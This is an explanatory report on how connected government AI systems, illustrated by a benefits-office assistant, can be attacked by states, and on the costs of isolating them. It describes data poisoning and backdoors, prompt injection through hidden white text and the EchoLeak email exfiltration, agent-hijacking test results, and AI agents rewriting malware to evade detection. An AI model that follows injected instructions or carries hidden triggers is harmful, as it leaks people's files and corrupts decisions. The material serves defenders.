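# Connecting or isolating government AI systems: state interference, security controls and the cost of an air gap

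## What a networked government AI system is, and what isolating it means

A government AI system is an AI model together with the computers, data and user accounts that officials need to use it. Tax authorities, benefits offices, intelligence agencies and armed forces run such systems. Many of the newer ones use large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise files, draft letters and write software. These systems are seldom isolated. Often the model runs on a company's servers, draws on the agency's files and receives updates over a network. Each link makes the system more useful but may also give a hostile state a way to spy on it, corrupt its answers or switch it off.

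Isolating the system means removing some of those links or putting guards on them. In the most extreme form, the air gap, a network has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network, so data crosses only when someone deliberately carries it. Most agencies isolate their systems much less than that. More isolation and less isolation both have drawbacks, which agencies now have to weigh for routine clerical software as well as for intelligence and military work.

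### The parts of a system: a benefits office assistant

In a hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker asks an AI assistant whether a claimant keeps her housing supplement now that her son has moved out. This kind of use is ordinary. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 17 AI uses at the US Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of all the uses the agency reported.

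The caseworker has already signed in with a user account, which determines whose files she may open. Supervisors, temporary staff and administrators have accounts too, and administrators can change the settings for everyone else.

Her question goes to the AI model, whose core is its weights, the learned numbers stored as a set of large files. Anyone with those files can run the model on suitable hardware. Servers, usually with specialised chips, load the weights and compute the answer. The servers may be in the basement or in a cloud company's data centre several states away.

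The weights contain much general knowledge, but not the office's current rulebook or the claimant's file. The system therefore uses retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The retrieval store is the searchable collection of those documents, such as benefit rules, internal guidance and perhaps case notes. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions has written that most government AI uses pair a general-purpose model with an agency's own data in this way. Wilcom also noted that if the search step does not enforce access limits, the model can pull in a document that the person asking has no right to see. In the benefits office, a trainee's question about one family could bring back notes on another.

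To settle the housing question, the assistant also needs the claimant's payment history, so the office connects it to databases and tools. With read access to the payments database, the assistant can leak its contents, and with write access it can change what people are paid. An assistant that uses tools to carry out several steps, such as checking a register, drafting a letter and sending it, is an AI agent.

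Two other parts, the update channel and the logs, are easy to forget. The update channel delivers new versions of the model, the software and the rules. A vendor can use it to replace the model overnight without anyone in the office touching a machine. The logs record who asked what, which documents the system retrieved and what it answered. Investigators need them after an incident, and spies want them because they gather the sensitive parts of every case in one place. The office may not own the logs. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network agency, sets the rules for companies that sell cloud computing to the US military. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) gives the cloud company ownership of the logs it creates about a customer's use of the service unless the contract provides otherwise.

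### Three kinds of failure, and four terms

Security specialists sort failures by whether the system has lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI.

Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret, including the model's weights, its training data, what users type and what the model answers. The benefits office loses confidentiality if an intruder copies logs containing claimants' addresses and medical details. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its data or the machines that run it. If someone changed a single income threshold in the retrieval store, the assistant could tell caseworkers for months that eligible families earn too much, without anyone noticing, because its answers would read as fluently as before. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The office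 loses availability if the vendor's service goes down on the day payments are due.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost vendors money, so vendors work to prevent them, and there is already a published framework for defending against the theft of weights. Vendors have no strong market incentive to prevent tampering, and there is no comparable framework for it. Tampering is also harder to find in AI than in ordinary software. Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions that people can inspect line by line, whereas a model learns its behaviour from enormous datasets, and planted examples can leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

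Planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves is called data poisoning. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a backdoored assistant might handle every claim correctly except those that quote a particular reference number, which it recommends for approval.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker needs no access to the model's training. For example, a claimant could upload a tenancy agreement with an instruction in white text to treat the claim as verified.

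A patch is a software change that closes a known security flaw. Patches come through the update channel, so an office that restricts the channel to keep attackers out also delays its own patches.

### Five isolation levels

The links an agency chooses determine the system's isolation level, which is how far it is cut off from the outside. The benefits office could choose any of five levels.

An agency could use a vendor's public AI service. Its caseworkers would sign in over the internet to the same service that private customers use, and the vendor would run nearly everything.

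The office could use a government-only cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for public bodies and their contractors. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs one called GovCloud, where agencies can choose among models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. The office would share the machines only with other public bodies and contractors, but a company would still operate them and the office would still reach them across a network.

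The agency could put the assistant on a network it runs itself, with the servers on its premises and its staff deciding what connects to what. This changes who controls the network more than it isolates the assistant, because an office network that carries email and web browsing has a path to the internet.

The office could build an enclave, a closed part of its network with stricter rules on what may enter, leave and run. The assistant and the case files would be inside the enclave, and the rest of the office would be outside. A cross-domain gateway or a data diode would connect the two. A cross-domain gateway is a guarded device that inspects data and passes what is approved between networks of different sensitivity. A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

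It could also use an air gap, and have someone carry in each new rulebook and each new version of the model. The usual technical definition, from Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data moves between them only by hand. That wording dates from before radios were built into so many devices. When an industry group that sets rules for web security certificates debated the term, one proposal, quoted in Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, was to add the words "or wirelessly".

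US officials' labels more often grade the information than describe the network. DISA assigns defence information to Impact Levels based on how sensitive it is and how much damage its loss would do, and each level has rules on who may share the machines and how users connect. DISA's guide defines only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Because the labels are based on the data, they only roughly match the five isolation levels.

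| Isolation level | Nearest US defence label | Who shares the machines | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's public service | Impact Level 2: public or low-sensitivity data | Anyone the vendor sells to | Internet |
| Government-only cloud region | Impact Levels 4 and 5: controlled unclassified information; level 5 also holds unclassified national security data | Level 4: mainly government bodies and their contractors. Level 5: federal users only | For most defence users, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
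| Network run by the agency | None of its own; an on-site defence cloud can hold data at several levels | The agency, sometimes sister agencies | The agency's network |
| Enclave behind a guarded gateway | Impact Level 6: Secret | Federal bodies and contractors working on Secret systems | The Pentagon's Secret network or another approved circuit |
| Air gap | Top Secret clouds, and some Secret clouds by their vendors' description | Cleared agencies | From inside the classified network |

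To qualify for Impact Level 2, in the first row, a service must first pass FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud products, at its middle grade or above. A company's ordinary consumer chatbot does not qualify just because it is on sale.

Levels 4 and 5 mainly hold controlled unclassified information, which the law requires agencies to protect even though it is not secret. Systems holding this information are not cut off from the internet, and the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, has its own internet access points. But DISA expects cloud services at these levels to keep working if the Pentagon disconnects from the internet during a conflict. Level 4 requires only strong software separation between customers, while level 5 requires machines that are physically separate from those serving anyone outside the federal government.

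"Air-gapped" is the label most likely to mislead. The gap is between the whole classified network and the internet, and the network itself may include many buildings and users. DISA describes an Impact Level 6 cloud as a Secret enclave, a "closed self-contained environment" on dedicated machines. Vendors use "air-gapped" for the same grade of system. AWS applies the term to its Secret cloud, and Palmer (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, announced Impact Level 6 approval for an "air-gapped appliance". AWS also has two Top Secret regions more than 1,000 miles apart, each with several groups of data centres, and customers can run one application across both.

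Under the stricter definition, a network that automatically receives files through a cross-domain gateway is an enclave, even if its vendor calls it air-gapped. An auditor who is told that a system is air-gapped should ask what crosses the boundary and how.

The labels also keep changing. DISA has since issued a newer release of its guide, which mainly affects the rules on which staff may have access, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). Pentagon announcements now mention an Impact Level 7, which the 2025 guide does not define. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) associates it with highly restricted data.

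Impact Levels are used only in defence, so a benefits office would ask for a FedRAMP certification instead. The names of those certifications also changed in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Low, Moderate and High became classes B, C and D, and a new class A covers providers still working towards class B, C or D.

### How widely governments use AI, and on which networks

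US civilian agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, in an inventory published by the White House budget office, OMB, in April 2026. About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the official rise of 105%, but Brookings found 69%, which implies a 2024 count of roughly 2,130. Brookings also attributes part of the increase to clearer reporting instructions.

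The total, however, is almost certainly too low. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk instead of use by use. An assistant bundled into office software may therefore never appear as a separate entry, even if caseworkers use it every day. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, which suggests that the total leaves out a lot. Generative AI, which produces text and images, has grown fastest. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, reports 32 such uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

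Military use is larger, and it runs on a networked platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had about 80,000 AI users when it opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. By June 2026 the platform had 1.5 million, according to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the figure was 1.7 million at the end of August, in a workforce of about 3 million. The department's releases count people who "have used" the platform, so the numbers don't measure how many depend on it daily.

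GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, and the department has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok that can handle controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Most of this AI runs in a government-only cloud, which is far less isolated than an air-gapped system.

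Classified networks also have commercial AI models. DISA approved Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for Secret data in early 2025, and Microsoft (2025) announced that the service was then authorised at every US classification level. In May 2026 the War Department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. It did not give the number of users on those networks.

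Much of this can fairly be called "tightly networked," and GenAI.mil is an example. Users can upload files, have the model retrieve information from their own documents, let it draw on the web and return to stored conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). They have also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents. In June the Department of War (2026) moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, onto the same platform. One login now gives access to several vendors' models, a policy library, personal files and the web.

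Civilian systems have fewer users in any one place, but they depend just as much on outside companies. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses with a recorded developer. The imagined benefits office would probably use a contractor too, so a vendor's staff, software and update channel would already be inside the office when the assistant goes live.

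## Identifying who might interfere and the routes that connections give them

A foreign state interested in the benefits office might want to read its files, distort its decisions, or shut it down at a chosen time. The aim determines how an intruder behaves once inside and how likely anyone is to notice.

### What a hostile state would want

Espionage is the most familiar aim. Benefits files hold addresses, bank details, medical histories and family ties, which an intelligence service can use to find people it wants to watch, recruit or threaten. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, apparently Russian state spies, who used the company's Claude models in a break-in at a North African government's technology authority. They copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. Spies usually leave a system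 working, because an outage would bring in people who might find them.

Quiet corruption of advice or decisions is harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne divide it into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. They think routine performance tests would catch sabotage fairly easily. A subverted model could pass those tests and still lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary. They consider state sabotage of AI unlikely at present, but expect it to become plausible once weapons and weapons research depend on AI.

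China has kept access to large parts of US critical infrastructure for years, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). US agencies warned in 2024 that one Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, was holding such access to disrupt services during a crisis. Where services rely on AI, an attacker can disrupt them without switching anything off. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms and degrading its accuracy. A fraud detector that flagged every second claim, for example, would hold up payments even with every machine running.

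An intruder can use the same foothold for any of these aims, so an official who finds one reading case files cannot tell whether the intruder also meant to block payments later.

### How much effort an attacker can spend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five grades by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching grade of attacker. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five grades and applies them to AI companies' research secrets.

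| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money but real access |
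| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on ordinary operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-grade operations a year, but only a handful at the top grade. A benefits office is unlikely to be the target of a billion-dollar, top-grade operation, but it could well be the target of an SL4-grade one.

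Its AI supplier may be in a different position. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the top security level published on behalf of a non-profit task force, adopts RAND's description of the top attacker. It mainly considers attacks on an AI company close to automating its own research, because rival states would have strong reasons to steal that work or prevent it. An office that rents a model from such a company is connected to a company that the best-resourced attackers want to break into. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic responded that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US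 agencies, NYT reports*.

RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 also requires FedRAMP's High grade, now called class D, so a cloud service certified only at class C does not meet it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

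The scale has limits for officials outside AI companies. RAND designed the levels to stop the theft of model weights, and left out data poisoning and most prompt injection. The benefits office has little reason to guard the weights of a model that anyone can download, but it does need to protect its case files. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore more useful to the office for deciding which attackers to plan for than for certifying that a system is safe.

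A state does not always need its full capacity to interfere. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. These methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

### A poisoned update from the vendor

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sold a network monitoring tool called Orion to many government agencies. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's production process and added hidden code to updates that it released in the spring of 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, so customers' machines accepted them as genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed the code. The hackers then chose which of these customers to pursue. The White House later said they went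 on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Nobody noticed for months. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

A valid signature shows who released an update and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not rule out tampering during the company's own production process. In this case, the customers who followed security advice and installed updates promptly were the ones exposed.

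The hidden code needed to contact its operators over the internet. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised it. An update to the benefits office's assistant could deliver an altered model in the same way, but a backdoor in that model might not need to contact anyone, so such a firewall might not stop it.

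### A stolen key to the sign-in service

When a caseworker signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity service issues a token, a digital pass that her computer sends to each application she opens. The provider signs every token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens without knowing a password.

In 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and read mail in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how it checked tokens made the key work for government and business accounts too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

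In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing the consumer keys by hand in 2021, to avoid further outages after a replacement contributed to a large one. It had no automatic system to take over, so an old key stayed in use. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

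The agencies' own precautions, such as strong passwords and second sign-in factors, did not stop the intrusion because the forged passes skipped the sign-in. The State Department caught it because the department paid for a more expensive licence that logged which emails each user opened, and its staff had written an alert for unusual patterns. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those logs, although Microsoft later offered them more widely at no extra cost.

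Hackers more often steal one person's access than the master key. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's 2026 account tricked officials into approving the attackers' sign-in through the cloud provider's genuine sign-in process. It obtained mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* identifies weak credentials and badly configured sign-in systems as the common way in for seven recent AI-driven incidents, though Tenable sells tools for finding such weaknesses. If the benefits office's assistant signs in as the caseworker, anyone who steals her access can search years of case files by asking it questions.

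### Flaws in servers the agency runs itself

An agency can avoid some of these risks by running its own servers, but it must then repair them itself. Microsoft offers its document-sharing software, SharePoint, as a cloud service and as a product that organisations install on their own machines. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in the installed version, while the cloud version was unaffected.

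Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, along with a third group based in China that used the flaws to spread ransomware. The Dutch security firm Eye Security, which had raised the alarm, counted more than 400 compromised systems. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons was among the victims, though the Energy Department said only a small number of systems were affected.

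Microsoft had issued an incomplete fix earlier that month. Even the full fix did not shut out an intruder who had already copied a server's cryptographic keys, so administrators had to replace the keys as well. A small benefits office with one part-time administrator might have installed the full fix, seen that SharePoint was working and left the intruder with a way back in.

An office would also fill its retrieval store from a system like SharePoint, so an attacker who controlled the SharePoint server could change what the assistant tells caseworkers.

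AI is shortening the time an agency has to respond. According to Anthropic's 2026 account, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to look for flaws in the software of network appliances, the devices that connect and guard office networks. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month. The group then tried to use working exploits against appliances owned by government organisations.

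### Maintenance staff abroad

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years relied on engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Pentagon rules kept those engineers from handling the systems directly, so they gave instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands. Some escorts lacked the skill to judge what the commands would do. The arrangement covered sensitive unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the levels at which most of the Pentagon's generative AI now runs.

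ProPublica did not report any sabotage or theft by the engineers. Within days Microsoft said it would stop using staff in China for this work, and the defence secretary ordered a review.

The escorts satisfied a rule about who could touch the system, but the people it was supposed to keep out still made the technical decisions. An auditor should therefore ask who writes the commands, who understands them and who could refuse to run them. A network diagram won't show the answers, because the connection passes through a conversation between two people. At a 2025 workshop, the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing recruits, the most serious category of threat to AI companies' secrets. A state could use the same methods on a support contractor.

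For the benefits office, the equivalent is the supplier's helpdesk. A technician who can restart the assistant remotely may also be able to read its logs or change its settings.

### Content the assistant reads

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, sending information from the employee's files to an outside address. The employee did not have to click on anything.

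Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, cite the Copilot flaw as an example of the danger of giving AI systems too much autonomy. Very many offices use Copilot, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it said that no customer had been attacked. Because the service was connected, Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and customers didn't have to do anything.

An attack can do more harm when an AI agent can act as well as answer. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the government body for testing advanced AI, published experiments on agent hijacking, its name for prompt injection aimed at agents. The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, travel bookings, chat messages and bank payments. In each test, a user gave the agent a legitimate task, and the researchers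 hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models.

The best existing attack worked in 11% of tests. The institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The strongest one worked in 81%. A system that withstands existing attacks may do badly against an attacker who studies it first, as a state would.

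The researchers added more serious goals, such as running an attacker's program, copying out a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. Across five hidden goals, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each goal, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent seems to have resisted some attacks however often the researchers repeated them, though it gave way to most. The higher figure is the better measure of the risk from an attacker who can send the office 25 emails for free.

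Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so its success rates shouldn't be applied to the models that agencies buy today. But the attack has now been used in a real crime. Anthropic's 2026 account describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed. The system disclosed the access keys it held, including working keys to several AI providers' services. The criminal used the stolen keys to continue the attack at the victim's expense, and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal also tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

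A benefits office has to read what claimants send it, so someone working for a foreign state can reach it by posing as a claimant, which requires no break-in and almost no money.

### Campaigns run largely by AI agents

RAND's scale rates attackers partly by how many people they have, and AI agents now do much of the work those people did. The first public account of a state campaign run this way was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who had used Claude against roughly 30 targets and breached a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, Axios reported. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step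 attacks on well-defended targets without close direction, but notes that the operation's actual impact is unknown.

Anthropic disrupted several later campaigns between December 2025 and August 2026. One was linked to Russia, and the hackers' methods matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds operation. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Their agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Attackers used to have to build a new tool each time defenders learned to detect the old one, and the agents did much of that work for them.

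The Chinese-speaking group that searched for flaws in network appliances targeted about 50 organisations. One lead agent divided the work among many others in parallel, and the group kept records so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. Anthropic identified two of the operators as university students. It did not establish that a government was directing them, although the group also collected material on subjects of interest to Chinese intelligence. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind it, so investigators who see an operation at SL4 on the RAND scale can no longer assume that 100 people and a state are behind it.

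These accounts come from a company that sees only misuse of its own models and has an interest in showing that it catches it, but other evidence points the same way. Tenable reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an autonomous AI attack on 13 August 2026. Paubox, drawing on The Register, described a campaign in July by suspected state-linked operators. Their agents took control of 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records in four days, before the operation spread to suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

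In November 2026, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers using a system dubbed exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Whether it was the first depends on how one defines "fully automated", since people still chose the targets in the earlier cases that Anthropic described. Google also found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, so an office that keeps good logs and reads them may be able to detect these attacks.

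In the latest case, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into several US agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* lists the affected systems as an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and Agriculture Department systems. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information. China denies involvement, and the attribution rests on unnamed officials. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November but did not publicly link the tool to these breaches or to China.

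ARTEX is open-source, so anyone can obtain it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI warned that intruders using it had in some cases gained privileged access in less than three hours. An office that reviews its alerts each morning would be too late to stop an intrusion that fast. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and have a person approve payments. The second recommendation would apply to much of a benefits office's daily work.

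### One compromise, many departments

Microsoft supplied the service or software in four of the five cases above: the mail system, SharePoint, the Pentagon's cloud and Copilot. This is partly because so much government work runs on its products. When many departments depend on one sign-in service or one model, an attacker who compromises it can reach all of them.

Even criminals can attack on a large scale. Anthropic describes hackers who broke into one online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The customers could have lost their data even if their own security was excellent.

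Shared models spread a different kind of harm. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model used daily in several departments could shape what institutions know and how they make decisions. Caseworkers in two offices who get the same wrong answer from the same model may take the agreement as confirmation. They also imagine a compromised coding assistant that puts small flaws into the software of banks, contractors and agencies. In their scenario, when the assistant's maker discovers the problem, nobody knows which software written with it over nine months is safe.

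There is still a good case for sharing. A large provider can hire better security staff than a benefits office, and it can repair everyone's system at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But sharing partly trades frequent small losses for rare large ones. Suppose ten departments run separate assistants, each with a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, 0.2 departments a year suffer one, and if the breaches are independent, all ten will practically never fail together. If they share one assistant with a 1% chance, the average falls to 0.1, but there is a 1% chance each year of losing all ten together. A government might reasonably accept that risk for drafting letters but not for payments.

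Separate systems can share a weakness. The victims of the SharePoint attacks ran their own servers, but those servers all ran software with the same flaw. An agency may also buy several models and still have a single point of failure. On the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, the choice of models limits the damage if one is corrupted, but every user comes in through the same login.

Shared dependence makes warnings more valuable. The State Department's alert in 2023 led Microsoft to the other victims of the stolen key. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the researchers disclose that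 they work for companies that sell AI security services, although information sharing is not the main thing those companies sell.

### Routes into the benefits office

The table below lists the routes a connected assistant would give an attacker. The last column shows who else an attack could reach, and therefore how much the office's safety depends on decisions made elsewhere.

| Route | Connection it uses | What an attacker could do in the office | Known use | Who else it could reach |
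|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | The update channel | Replace or alter the software or the model | Russian intelligence (SolarWinds, 2020) | Every customer that installs the update |
| Sign-in service | The cloud provider's identity system | Enter as any user and read mail or case files | China-linked hackers (Storm-0558, 2023) | Every department that uses the service |
| Caseworker's account | Remote sign-in | Read or change whatever she can | Russian-linked hackers (Anthropic, 2026) | Offices that trust messages from her account |
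| Office-run servers | Servers reachable from the internet | Copy or edit the retrieval store, and keep a way back in | Chinese state groups and a ransomware group (SharePoint, 2025) | Anyone running the same flawed software |
| Remote maintenance | Support staff's access | Change settings or copy logs during a repair | No known misuse (digital escorts, 2025) | Every customer the same staff support |
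| Content the assistant reads | Uploads, email and web pages | Leak files the assistant can open, or misuse its tools | Researchers (EchoLeak, 2025); criminals, against AI companies (2026) | Other offices with the same assistant, if the attacker repeats the trick |

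## Choosing how far to isolate the system

Every attack route into the benefits office depends on a connection, so the office can close a route by cutting or guarding that connection. The options range from dividing up its own network to a full air gap, and most agencies combine them. Whichever it chooses, the office still has to let some files in. These include everyday documents from strangers, such as a two-page PDF of a claimant's tenancy agreement, and occasional, much larger files from the vendor, such as a new version of the assistant's model, which might be a terabyte of weights.

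### From segmentation to a full air gap

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts separated by firewalls, so that a machine in one part can reach another part only if a rule allows it. This limits how far an intruder can spread, so someone who takes over the office's SharePoint server can't go straight on to the payments database. The tenancy agreement would arrive at a public upload site in one segment, and a firewall rule would let a single program copy it to the document store in another. An administrator would download the new model to a third segment and copy it from there to the model server. The firewalls control which machines can connect to each other, but usually nothing checks what the PDF or the model contains.

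An allow-list names the few addresses a machine may contact, and the firewall blocks the rest. Under the Japanese internal affairs ministry's security guideline for local governments, *地方公共団体における情報セキュリティポリシーに関するガイドライン* (総務省, 2026), a municipality whose most sensitive systems must reach an outside service has to restrict the connection by machine address and type of traffic. An allow-list would have cut the SolarWinds code off from its operators. It would also make it harder for an assistant to follow a hidden instruction to send files to an unfamiliar address.

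But an allow-list doesn't protect against anyone on the list. The benefits office's model server would fetch the new weights from the vendor's download address, the only one it may contact, and the firewall would let them through even if someone had tampered with them at the vendor. Careless entries also weaken the list. If the office lists a cloud storage service where anyone can rent space, an attacker can rent some and receive the stolen files there.

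A cross-domain gateway receives a file on one side, checks it against a policy and sends an approved copy out on the other. An attacker outside therefore never gets a live session with a machine inside. The more advanced filters are generally not available in off-the-shelf products, according to text from the US standards body NIST that Thiergart and colleagues reprint in their draft SL5 standard.

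Sapporo's audit checklist, *β´モデルを採用する場合の追加監査項目* (札幌市), lists ways to make a file safe before it enters the inner network. Staff can extract only the text, convert the file to an image PDF, remove risky components, or inspect it themselves while software scans for unknown malware. All four work against malicious code, but not equally well against prompt injection. If the tenancy agreement contains an instruction in white text, extracting the text keeps the instruction and makes it look like the rest of the document. Converting the page to an image discards the hidden text, so the model receives roughly what a caseworker would see, although it may still read very faint lettering. An office that feeds documents to a model therefore has a reason to prefer images, even though they are harder to search.

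A gateway can do less to check the new model. It can verify the vendor's signature, but no filter can detect whether a terabyte of model weights contains a backdoor.

A data diode is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards. An office that points the diode inwards can bring in documents and models without letting intruders take case files out through it. The sending side gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so the equipment sends extra copies or error-correcting data, and someone inside checks that the file is complete. On a one-gigabit-per-second link, the PDF would cross almost instantly and the model would take about 2.2 hours. The caseworker would have to sit inside the enclave to use the assistant, since its answers couldn't come back through the diode.

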